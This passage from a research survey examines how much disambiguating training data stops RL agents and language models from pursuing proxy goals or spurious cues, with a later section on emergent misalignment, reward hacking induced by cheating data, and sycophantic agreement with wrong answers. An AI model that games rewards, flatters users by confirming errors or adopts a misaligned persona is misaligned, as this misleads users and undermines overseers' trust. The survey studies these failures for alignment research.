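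A region covering a fifth of the level was enough in CoinRun, while the maze agents went on using location in much larger regions. What the agents see may explain part of this difference. CoinRun's screen shows only the area around the character and moves with it, so a coin halfway through the level looks much like a coin near the end, except that the wall is missing. The maze agents see the whole maze at once, so cheese moved to the bottom left appears in a part of the image where it rarely or never appeared in training.

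Moving the goal the same distance in game coordinates could therefore change the input a little in CoinRun and a lot in the maze. The mouse also has to leave its route to the corner to reach distant cheese, while coins often lie close to the route to the right. This explanation is speculative, but retraining the maze agents with a view centered on the mouse would test the part about vision. If they then needed only a small training region, distance across the image would probably matter more than distance through the maze.

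### Wide regions with rare displacement

In the follow-up experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues set α separately from the size of the region. Widening the region did not help ordinary training, which produced agents with low returns at every size from 1 to 13 when the cheese could be anywhere in the test mazes.

How often the cheese moved explains why this result seems to contradict the two earlier experiments. The text doesn't state α, but at size 13 the region is the whole grid, so the training levels are the same as in the main experiments. Ordinary training succeeded there at a share of about 10% and failed here, so the share here was probably smaller.

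| Experiment | Levels with the target away from its usual place | Farthest the target moved in training | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, maze with region size 5 | Over 90% | 4 rows and 4 columns | Reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes selected by Mini and colleagues |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun with the rightmost 20% | About 67% | 20% of the level's length | Reached coins anywhere in the level |
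| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, maze with region sizes 1 to 13 | At most α, probably below 10% | Up to the whole maze | Low return at every size |

In the first two experiments, an agent that ignored the target would have lost reward often, even though the target never moved far. In the third, widening the region moved the cheese farther but couldn't raise the share of displaced levels above α, so a mouse that ran to the corner still did well enough in training at every region size.

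The results of regret-based training support this reading. These methods used the same restricted levels but replayed those with displaced cheese more often, and in some cases the resulting agents also reached cheese elsewhere in the maze. The methods' level edits never moved the cheese, so the agents still trained only on cheese inside the region. Frequent training on small displacements can therefore be enough to teach an agent to pursue distant cheese, at least with some region sizes and training methods.

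The low returns are therefore weak evidence about distance. To compare frequency and distance, an experimenter would need to test several values of α at each region size, including values high enough for ordinary training to succeed. If agents trained with cheese two squares away needed a much larger α than agents trained with cheese anywhere, distance would have an effect separate from that of frequency.

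### Moving the cheese for one trained agent

All these designs train a new agent for each region size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead mapped how one trained agent performs with the cheese at each of 122 positions in the same maze. Agents trained at higher values of α, or with more advanced methods for selecting levels, succeeded at more of the positions.

This gradual spread is across agents, so it doesn't establish that any one agent fails gradually as the cheese moves away. It does help explain intermediate scores. An average return of 0.5 could mean that an agent reaches the cheese half the time at every position, or always in half the maze and never in the rest. In the maps, success varies by position, so at least part of an intermediate average comes from agents that succeed in some places and fail in others.

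Some maps also have "blind spots", positions where the agent fails. These isolated failures don't fit a simple rule based on distance. A mouse that always ran to the corner would miss cheese everywhere off its route, while one whose aim got worse with distance would fail more often in the farther parts of the maze. Plotting the success rate against distance could almost completely hide a blind spot. If an agent failed at 3 of 13 equally distant positions, its success rate at that distance would be 77%, which could easily look like the start of a smooth decline.

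The maps don't show where the mouse went when it failed. It might have gone to the corner, which would suggest a proxy goal, or got stuck behind a wall on the way to the cheese, which would be a loss of skill. A square that the mouse couldn't reach because of walls would also look like a blind spot, but that blind spot would appear on every agent's map.

Chance may also account for some blind spots. The agent played for 512 steps at each position, and an episode ended after 128 steps if the agent hadn't reached the cheese, so a total failure means it failed only four episodes. An agent that reached the cheese half the time would fail all four about 6% of the time, which could produce several false blind spots on a map of 122 positions. Running more episodes at each apparent blind spot would show which ones were real.

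Mini and colleagues also moved the cheese through mazes with fixed walls. In each of 100 mazes, they placed it on every open square in turn and calculated how strongly the size-5 network favored the direct path there. This covers many more wall layouts, but their measure would hide a sudden change. It is the geometric mean of the network's action probabilities along the path:

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

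where pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i of a path with n steps.

The formula makes short and long paths comparable, but it dilutes the effect of a single bad decision. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the network takes the correct action with probability 0.99 at every step except the one at the decision square, where the probability is 0.05. The mouse follows the whole path only about 4% of the time, yet the score is 0.85. If the probability at the decision square were 0.99, the score would be 0.99. A near-total switch to the corner would therefore look like a modest decline. The probability at the decision square alone would be a better measure.

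### Predicting when the mouse takes the cheese

The most detailed evidence on distance comes from the 5,239 runs of the size-5 network. Mini and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from three distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their fitted equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405·a − 0.577·b − 0.516·c,

where

- p is the probability of reaching the cheese,
- a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner,
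- b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese,
- c is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was larger. The researchers fitted the regression to 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits. On average, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the test mazes. Always predicting success would have been correct in 71.4%, so the regression made about 38% fewer errors.

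The distances in the equation are probably measured in standard deviations from the average. If so, and if the distances are roughly normally distributed, the equation implies an average success rate of about 71%, which matches the overall rate of 71.4% in the data. The distances can't be numbers of squares, because the network would then almost never reach cheese 15 squares from the corner, which is hard to reconcile with that overall rate.

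The table gives the equation's predictions as the cheese gets farther from the corner, with b and c at their averages.

| Distance from cheese to corner | Predicted chance of reaching the cheese |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 94% |
| Average | 80% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 49% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 19% |

Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve to any data, so the smooth decline isn't a finding.

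The accuracy of the predictions is better evidence about a threshold. If the network had switched from cheese to corner at the same corner distance in every maze, that distance alone would have predicted almost every outcome, but it predicted only 77.3%. This rules out a sharp threshold shared by all mazes, though each maze could still have its own, depending on its walls.

### Which distances matter

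Removing the straight-line distance to the corner lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing b lowered it only to 81.9%, and removing c only to 81.7%. The distance from the decision square could still be important, because b and c are two versions of it and have a correlation of 0.886, so either one can largely replace the other.

The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was also a better predictor by itself than the number of steps between them (77.3% against 73.2%). This suggests that the cheese's position in the image matters more than the length of the route. Plotting success only against the number of steps could therefore miss part of the effect.

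The distance from the decision square to the corner alone predicted the outcome no more accurately than assuming success every time. One might expect this distance to matter if the mouse were choosing the nearer of two targets, but accuracy can miss such an effect when one outcome is so common. If a greater distance raised the chance of reaching the cheese from 60% to 80%, the best prediction would be "reaches the cheese" at both distances, and accuracy would not improve.

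Mini and colleagues think that seeing cheese nearby makes the network more likely to pursue it. The straight-line distance to the cheese, ignoring walls, helped to predict the outcome even after they had accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the network were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, only the number of steps would matter.

However, the coefficient of c is less reliable than the other two. It is −0.516 in the regression with three distances but +0.523 in the one with six. The researchers report that its sign never changed in 2,000 random splits of the data or 200 random selections of variables, which is hard to reconcile with those two values. They are also more cautious about c than about b.

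The results were similar for networks trained with other region sizes. For each size from 3 to 15, Mini and colleagues fitted the same regression to about 550 mazes. The coefficients of a and b were negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient of c was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

The effect of distance from the corner also showed no clear decline as the training region grew, with a coefficient of −1.935 at size 3 and −1.726 at size 15. This fits the finding by Langosco and colleagues that the networks still used location when the region was large, but the coefficient doesn't measure how often they failed. A network that misses the cheese in 5% of mazes can have the same coefficient as one that misses it in 30%, as long as their failures depend on distance in the same way. The smaller samples are also noisy. For the size-5 network, the coefficient of b was −0.348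 in the smaller sample and −0.577 in the full one.

All these results come from comparing different mazes, so other factors could vary along with distance. Maze size is an obvious candidate because only a large maze can have cheese far from the corner. The researchers did not include it among the 11 variables they tested. If the network got lost more often in large mazes, some of its apparent preference for the corner could be poor navigation.

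Mini and colleagues avoid this problem in one example, which compares two mazes. The straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner are the same in both, but the path to the cheese is longer in one. The network was far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer path. This is direct evidence that path length matters, though it comes from only one pair of mazes.

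### A proxy, an imprecise goal or both

A mouse with a pure proxy goal would turn toward the corner at every decision square, no matter how near the cheese was. The networks for region sizes 1 and 2 fit this description, at least for cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner. The size-5 network doesn't, because it usually reached the cheese.

An imprecise goal would produce a different kind of miss. With a partial pull toward the corner, as in Model A, the mouse would tend to stop between the cheese and the corner. If its aim got worse with distance, as in Model B, it would stop at scattered points around the cheese. In the example runs that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse instead either goes to the cheese or ignores it and heads for the corner, which looks more like a choice between two targets.

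Model C, with two competing goals, therefore fits best. The regression has the same form, but with three distances instead of one. On this account, the network contains a full proxy goal, yet its success, averaged over many mazes, declines gradually with distance. Under the conjecture, this would count as an imprecise goal.

The published statistics can't show whether the failure is sudden or gradual, because they record only whether the mouse reached the cheese. A mouse that stopped one square short of the cheese counts the same as one that ran to the corner, and in some mazes the mouse went to neither. When it did head for the corner, it tended to stop short, so even its pursuit of the proxy was imprecise.

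Evidence from inside the network also gives some support for two goals. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced that activity with activity from mazes where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The action changed in only 11% when the replacement came from mazes with the cheese in the same position. The network therefore uses the cheese's position when it chooses a route, which it would not need to do if its only goal were to reach the corner.

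The researchers also changed the two tendencies separately. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it less likely to go for the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could reach a higher point at the top right. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, and combining the edits produced both effects.

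This is what one would expect if the cheese and the corner attracted the mouse separately, but it isn't conclusive. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the network pursue cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and an agent with a single, imprecise goal would also change its route if it couldn't see its target.

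Each maze also contributed only one run, so the regression can't separate the two readings of Model C, random choices and fixed breaking points. Repeating the runs would separate them, but it would be quicker to read the probability the network gives each action. Mini and colleagues already read these probabilities at the decision squares of 100 mazes to measure the effects of their edits.

The same method could produce a displacement curve without further training. An experimenter would keep the walls fixed, move the cheese to each open square, and record the probability that the agent turns toward it at the decision square. The decision square moves with the cheese, so the distance from the corner isn't the only thing that changes, and the experimenter would have to record both distances. Within a single maze, a gradual drift in probability from near 1 to near 0 would indicate that the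 odds change gradually, while a jump would indicate a threshold, which an average over many mazes could hide.

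## The same experiments in classifiers and language models

By 2020, a year before the first CoinRun results, language researchers were adding small numbers of training examples that break a misleading correlation. They worked mostly with *classifiers*, networks that assign a label to each input. A superficial cue that predicts the right label in training takes the place of the corner or the end of the level. The share of such examples needed to stop the network from relying on the cue ranged from none to half of the training data, depending largely on how easily the network could detect the intended feature.

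### Cues and goals

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical failure. BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because both contain the same words. In 90% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second. BERT relied on the overlap despite the other 10%.

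Counterexamples correspond to distinguishing levels in the mazes, so their share of the training data corresponds to α. As in the mazes, each value of α requires training a new network.

A cue that a classifier uses is not yet a goal, though. The CoinRun agent's behavior can be described as pursuit because the agent skillfully got past obstacles and monsters to reach the wrong place. A classifier produces one label and does nothing to bring the cue about. A cue could become part of a proxy goal if an agent used it to choose a target, as the maze agent did when it went for the yellow gem.

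Learning from counterexamples is also easier for a classifier, because it gets the correct label for each one, whatever it predicted. A mouse that always runs to the corner learns about cheese elsewhere only if it happens to reach the cheese. A share of counterexamples large enough for a classifier could therefore be too small for an agent.

### False cues in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to particular tasks or behavior. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied its side effects in Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. When a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may answer that he didn't. Its training data included about 250 questions in the same format that had false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The correct response to these was to deny the premise, so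 the format became a cue for denial.

To test this explanation, Murray and colleagues varied the number of these denials and the number of correctly answered true-premise questions in the training data. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the models less likely to reject true facts. Every model still rejected false facts more than 90% of the time, so they kept the intended behavior. The researchers show the rates for true facts only in plots and don't identify a threshold.

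The experiment does show that the share of counterexamples can be misleading. If the data contained 250 denials and 250 correct answers to true-premise questions, counterexamples would make up half of the questions in this format but less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples. The share among inputs that contain the cue is more useful, because other inputs provide little evidence about the cue.

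The 250 denials came from a set of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users. Leaving out this set lowered the background rate of denials, so the same number of invention questions had a different effect depending on the rest of the training data.

Counterexamples also need to resemble the cases where the model goes wrong. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemma, a small Google model, on greatest common divisor problems. In some of them, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. Agreeing with the user therefore earned the same training score as checking the arithmetic, which is equivalent to α = 0.

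After training, the model more often confirmed wrong answers about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. Azarbal and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the increase. They then added examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities, but only corrections about divisors made the model confirm fewer wrong answers about divisors. The results varied a lot across six seeds, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

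A simpler experiment by the same researchers separates the number of counterexamples from their type. They taught Gemma a rule for assigning colors to points, each paired with a word. They then trained it to reverse the colors for nine positive-emotion words, using 20 points per word. Its accuracy for every other category of word fell to zero.

Next, they added 20 examples containing one word from another category, which made up 10% of the new training set. The model usually learned the correct colors for that word but not for other words in its category. When the added 10% contained one random string of characters instead, the model recovered much of its accuracy on other random strings too. Adding examples of five words from one category, which made up 36% of the training set, also improved accuracy in some categories that the researchers hadn't added.

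Some recent studies vary the level of spuriousness but can't locate a threshold. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models at two levels, 10% and 90%. On one instruction-following task, the average accuracy of three models trained by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, fell from 0.401 to 0.371. Two levels are too few to show whether a decline is steady or sudden. On another task, the average at the 10% level was 0.119, but one model scored 0.340 and the other two scored 0.013 or less, so those two had almost no room to get worse.

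*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images after fine-tuning them on six mixes of data. Images with misleading cues made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the mix, and ordinary images made up the rest. As the share of misleading images rose, two models became more accurate on new types of misleading cue but less accurate on ordinary images. The keys-and-chests agents had a similar problem when they trained only on distinguishing levels. Experiments that vary α therefore also need to measure performance on ordinary inputs.

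### Small doses of disambiguating sentences

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave one of the clearest early reports of a threshold in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They built 20 sentence-classification tasks, each with two rules that fit the training data equally well. One rule used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other used a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contained "the". The two rules gave different labels on the test sentences.

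The researchers replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that supported only the linguistic rule. With about 10,000 training sentences, that meant 0, 10, 30 or 100 examples. They also varied the amount of *pretraining*, the general language training that comes before fine-tuning. They trained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and included the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

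Warstadt and colleagues scored each network from −1, if it always followed the surface rule, to 1, if it always followed the linguistic rule. They report a "phase transition" at which the linguistic rule begins to overtake the surface rule.

| Words in pretraining | Share of disambiguating sentences at the transition |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Transition not complete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
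| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

The same fine-tuning data therefore produced different rules in networks with different amounts of pretraining. More pretraining mainly made networks more likely to use linguistic features they could already represent. In separate tests with no competing cue, most networks learned both types of feature, and the researchers excluded those that didn't.

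The word "transition" describes scores pooled across all 20 tasks, and results differed widely between tasks. Even without disambiguating examples, most networks preferred the linguistic rule to sentence length. When the rival cue was title case and the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb, the public RoBERTa needed 10 disambiguating examples, while the networks with 100 million and 1 billion words of pretraining needed 100. The pooled scores could therefore hide a sharp threshold in each task. As in CoinRun, the doses are too far apart to show how abrupt the change is.

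### How easily the network can detect the feature

Lovering and colleagues asked whether they could predict how many counterexamples a network would need. They measured the ease of extracting a feature by its *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels with the help of a classifier:

- Train the classifier on a small block of labeled examples.
- Use it to predict the labels in the next block. Each correct label costs −log₂(q) bits, where q is the probability that the classifier gave it.
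- Add the new block to the training data, retrain, and repeat until no blocks remain.
- Add up the costs, including the cost of sending the first block without a classifier.

Encoding a label takes 0.15 bits if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 1 bit if the classifier is guessing between two labels. Features that a classifier learns quickly therefore have short descriptions.

In one experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, describing it took 290 bits, slightly fewer than describing the cue. The network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training sequences contained the cue without the intended feature. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, describing it took almost 398,000 bits, and the network kept following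 the cue even with a large share of counterexamples.

The researchers found the same pattern with 20 pairs of features in English sentences. They fine-tuned language models on about 2,000 sentences, of which 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% were counterexamples. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model's F-score, a combined measure of missed positives and false positives, was above 0.99. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the cue, the lower this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5.

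A score cutoff like this can locate a threshold but can't show that the change is abrupt. Suppose one network's error rate on counterexamples is 80%, 50%, 20% and 0% at four increasing shares, and another's is 80%, 80%, 80% and 0%. Both networks first pass the cutoff at the fourth share, although the first improves steadily and the second improves all at once. So the correlations are evidence about what moves the threshold, not about how abrupt the change is. Lovering and colleagues also note that they didn't establish a causal relationship. The maze experiment with extra dish channels is closer to a causal test, because the researchers changed only how easily the network could detect the dish.

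*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) adds that counterexamples often hurt performance before they help, particularly when they make up about 1% or less of the training data. An experimenter who tested only 0% and 1% might wrongly conclude that counterexamples don't work.

### Feature ease in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned with proximal policy optimization. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a second network scored how positive the text was. The reward favored positive text when the prompt contained the intended feature and negative text when it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the cue was the word "review" before the rating.

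Performance on prompts with the cue alone again depended on how easy the intended feature was to extract. With the easiest features, GPT-2 earned high rewards on these prompts without counterexamples. Three progressively harder tasks needed counterexample shares of 1%, 5% and 50%.

The 50% figure probably doesn't mark a switch to the intended rule. As counterexamples replaced other prompts, negative text became the correct response more often. If counterexamples make up a share α of the prompts, and the rest are split equally between prompts with both features and prompts with neither, four simple rules give the following results.

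| Rule | Both features | Neither feature | Cue only | Intended feature only (test only) | Share correct in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the intended feature | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Follow the cue | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 1 − α |
| Always write negative text | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong | (1 + α)/2 |
| Write positive text only if both features are present | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong | 1 |

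Once α is above one third, always writing negative text is correct for more training prompts than following the cue. At α = 0.5, always writing negative text is correct for 75% of them and following the cue for 50%. In the hardest task, Cruz and colleagues found that reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply when counterexamples were common. They suggest that GPT-2 had learned to behave as if the intended feature were never present. If so, it earned high reward on cue-only prompts by writing negative text regardless of the prompt.

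The last rule in the table is harder to detect. It adds an unnecessary condition to the intended rule, but no training prompt penalizes it at any value of α, because the intended feature never appears without the cue. The experiments by Lovering and colleagues also lack training examples with the intended feature alone. In their number sequences, the networks learned to handle inputs with both features but not always inputs with only the intended one. More counterexamples also didn't reliably improve GPT-2's performance on prompts with only the intended feature. Warstadt and colleagues avoided the problem by including both kinds of disambiguating sentence.

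### Mixed grammatical data

A network can also switch rules when the task itself contains no counterexamples. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", while the shortcut produces one that begins with "Doesn't". All the training questions fit both rules, so α was zero throughout.

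The researchers instead varied a second task, in which the model copied statements. Some statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn, and others had clauses only at the end. Each training set contained 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy, and the researchers trained models from 50 seeds on each of five mixtures.

Models trained to copy mostly statements with clauses in the middle usually learned the correct rule for questions, while those trained to copy mostly statements with clauses at the end usually learned the shortcut. On mixed data, runs with different seeds could settle on different rules. Whatever the mixture, every run that stabilized ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on questions where the two rules gave different answers.

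In other runs, accuracy never settled. To find these runs, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes in accuracy from one test to the next. Over 300,000 steps, a model that rose once from 0% to 100% would have an average change of about 0.7 percentage points, whether the rise was sudden or slow. A model that alternated between 20% and 80% at every test would average 60 points.

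An unstable model's score depends on when training stops. A model with a final accuracy of 60% could seem to have learned a slightly wrong version of the correct rule, even though it followed the shortcut much more often a few thousand steps earlier. Unlike a single test at the end, testing a series of models saved during training can distinguish an unstable model from one that consistently follows a slightly wrong rule.

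The variety of sentence structures mattered as well as the mixture. When the researchers used only statements with clauses in the middle and fewer than five sentence structures, models were stable but did not learn a general rule. They applied the correct rule to structures they had seen and failed on new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, models reliably learned the correct rule.

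### Adding harmful examples

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Experiments on it also vary the contents of the fine-tuning data, but the dose is the share of bad examples, which directly teach something the designers would reject. In the coin and cue experiments, the training signal is correct and the dose removes an ambiguity.

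*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tests GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after fine-tuning on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. With 10% incorrect data, technical performance and safety dropped sharply compared with the original model. The paper warns that performance and alignment can become ten or more times worse once incorrect data exceeds 10% to 25% of the total, and describes models as "catastrophically unreliable" when less than half the data is correct.

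A 10% threshold therefore means opposite things in the two types of experiment. In the corner maze, about 10% distinguishing levels was enough to correct the goal, while in GPT-4o, 10% incorrect data was enough to do serious damage. GPT-4o's technical performance also fell, so its failure was partly a loss of skill.

Comparing fine-tuned models with the original model doesn't show how much of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence that the incorrect data matters. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on bad advice but not after training on corresponding good advice. With mixed data, the result depended on the fraction that was incorrect.

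The contrast between the two types of dose isn't absolute. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation between a task and a persona. If every example of insecure code also fits a malicious persona, training can't separate writing the code from adopting the persona. A counterexample would then have to show that the bad behavior applies only to the narrow task.

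In a similar experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on harmful medical advice mixed with about 300 examples of good behavior on other subjects. The good examples didn't improve the model's general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but made the model worse at the narrow task. By contrast, in *Persona Features*, training GPT-4o on 200 benign examples *after* the harmful training fully suppressed its misalignment from insecure code. The models and data differ, but the two results suggest that the order of training may matter as much as the number of examples.

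Model size and training length may also shift any threshold for harmful data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds that models usually master the narrow task before becoming broadly misaligned. A curve measured at the end of training could therefore show a threshold that one measured earlier would not.

The amount of training data needed to produce other unwanted behavior varies widely across experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), training on a very small amount of cheating data before reinforcement learning was enough to cause *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system, in models that otherwise resisted it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew as a power law with the number of preference examples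 and took at least 75,000 examples to reach the level of the fully trained model. Under a power law, doubling the data multiplies the effect by the same factor at any size, so sycophancy did not jump suddenly at 75,000 examples.

### Where thresholds fall, and what they reveal about the goal

In the cue experiments, the share of counterexamples needed to make networks use the intended feature instead of the cue varied. Networks needed fewer when the intended feature was easy to detect relative to the cue, and when pretraining had already made them likely to use it. The other training data could also change the share needed.

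Shares from different studies are also hard to compare because the same share can represent very different numbers of examples. A share of 0.1% meant 2 sentences in Lovering and colleagues' experiments with language models, 10 sentences in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, and 200 examples in the experiment with number sequences. Researchers should therefore report the number and variety of counterexamples as well as their share.

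None of these studies separates a proxy goal from an imprecise one. Each builds in a cue and measures how often the network follows it, so a network that relies fully on neither the cue nor the intended feature gets an intermediate score. Relatedly, *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) shows that two common measures, the strength of a false correlation and accuracy on the worst-performing group of inputs, are not enough to identify the tendencies behind a learner's behavior.

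Two of the learned rules do resemble an imprecise goal. One adds the cue as an unnecessary condition, and the other is the correct grammatical rule but works only for familiar sentence structures. But there is no measurement for either rule of how performance changes as inputs move gradually away from the training data.

Qin and colleagues' grammar task could provide one. They already measure how different two sentence structures are by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. An experimenter could plot one trained model's accuracy against the distance from each test sentence to the nearest structure in training, using only sentences on which the two rules give different answers. A model that had learned the correct rule for a few structures might get worse as the distance grew. A model that fully followed the shortcut would score 0% at every distance, so its plot would show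 no sudden drop.

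## Checking whether a threshold is real

The choice of test points, axes, averaging method and definition of success can make a gradual change look abrupt or hide an abrupt one. Six checks catch the most common errors. Fitting a curve comes last because any earlier mistake will affect the fit.

### 1. Test inside the gap

An apparent threshold is suspect when nearly all of the change falls between two neighboring test points. If an agent succeeds in 95% of levels at one displacement and 5% at the next one tested, its success rate could drop suddenly or decline gradually across the whole gap. Testing a displacement halfway between them shows which half contains most of the change, and that half can be divided again.

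In the corner maze, ordinary training failed when 3% of levels were distinguishing levels and succeeded when about 10% were. A test at the geometric midpoint, about 5.5%, would halve this gap on a ratio scale, and two more rounds of halving might narrow it to between 5.5% and 6.4%. With eight seeds per share and 40 minutes per run, all three rounds would take 16 hours of computing. An intermediate score at one of the new shares would suggest a gradual change, unless it was an average of successful and failed runs. The CoinRun series has a similar gap between 0% and 1%.

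A numerical score for abruptness doesn't solve the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, studied claims that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. To find candidates, they used a score from earlier work. Apart from its sign, the score is

(highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²),

where yᵢ is the performance of the i-th model in order of size. A high score means that performance changed a lot overall but very little between most neighboring sizes.

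The score depends on where the test points are placed as well as on the curve. Suppose performance is 0 up to x = 4, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 6, and stays there. With tests at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, four of the five changes between neighboring tests are zero, so the median change is zero and the score is infinite. With tests at 0, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 and 10, four of the six changes are 0.25, so the median is 0.25 and the score is 4.

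### 2. Plot both scales

A logarithmic axis can make a steady rise look like a late jump, as the maze curves illustrated. A linear axis can cause the opposite error. Suppose test return rises by 0.2 each time the training share becomes ten times larger:

| Training share | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test return | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

These points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis from 0% to 10%, the curve looks like a sudden jump followed by a plateau, because half of the rise happens below 0.1% and three quarters below 1%.

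An apparent threshold comes from the choice of scale if the curve is steep on a linear axis but gentle on a logarithmic one, or the reverse. If the change is narrow on both, the scale can't explain it. For example, on an axis from 0.001% to 10%, a rise that begins at 4% and ends at 5% takes up about a tenth of the length if the axis is linear and about 2% if it is logarithmic.

A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues break the axis to include it. This is reasonable, but it makes the distance on the page between 0% and 0.001% arbitrary, so a steep line across the break isn't evidence of a threshold.

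### 3. Plot every run

Suppose eight agents differ only in random seed, and each plays 256 distinguishing levels. Four of them succeed in 5% of the levels and four in 95%. Their mean success rate is 50%, which is also the mean for eight agents that each succeed about half the time.

| | Four runs at 5%, four at 95% | Eight runs at about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation between runs | About 0.48 | About 0.03 |
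| Standard error of the mean | About 0.17 | About 0.01 |

The 0.03 is the sampling error from 256 levels, √(0.5 × 0.5/256). A much larger standard deviation means that the runs differ by more than sampling error. It doesn't prove that they form two groups, because scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. A plot with one dot per run shows whether there are two groups.

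A graph that shows only means and standard errors still gives some evidence of how the runs are spread, because multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard deviation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues shade their curves to one standard error. If the agents from four of their eight seeds went to the corner and the other four went to the cheese, the shading would extend about 0.17 on each side of the mean.

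The number of runs limits what this check can find. If each run is equally likely to learn either goal, three runs will all learn the same one 25% of the time, while eight runs will do so less than 1% of the time. Detecting rare outcomes takes many more runs. If 10% of runs learn the proxy, there is a 43% chance that none of eight runs will learn it.

Training only one agent per share can cause a different error, which is to make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance of learning the intended goal rises steadily across five shares, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and each agent scores either 5% or 95%. An experimenter who trains one agent at each share has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 95%. With other seeds, the jump could appear at a different share.

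In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in language models. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores split into a high group and a low group. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the mean score, the fraction of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

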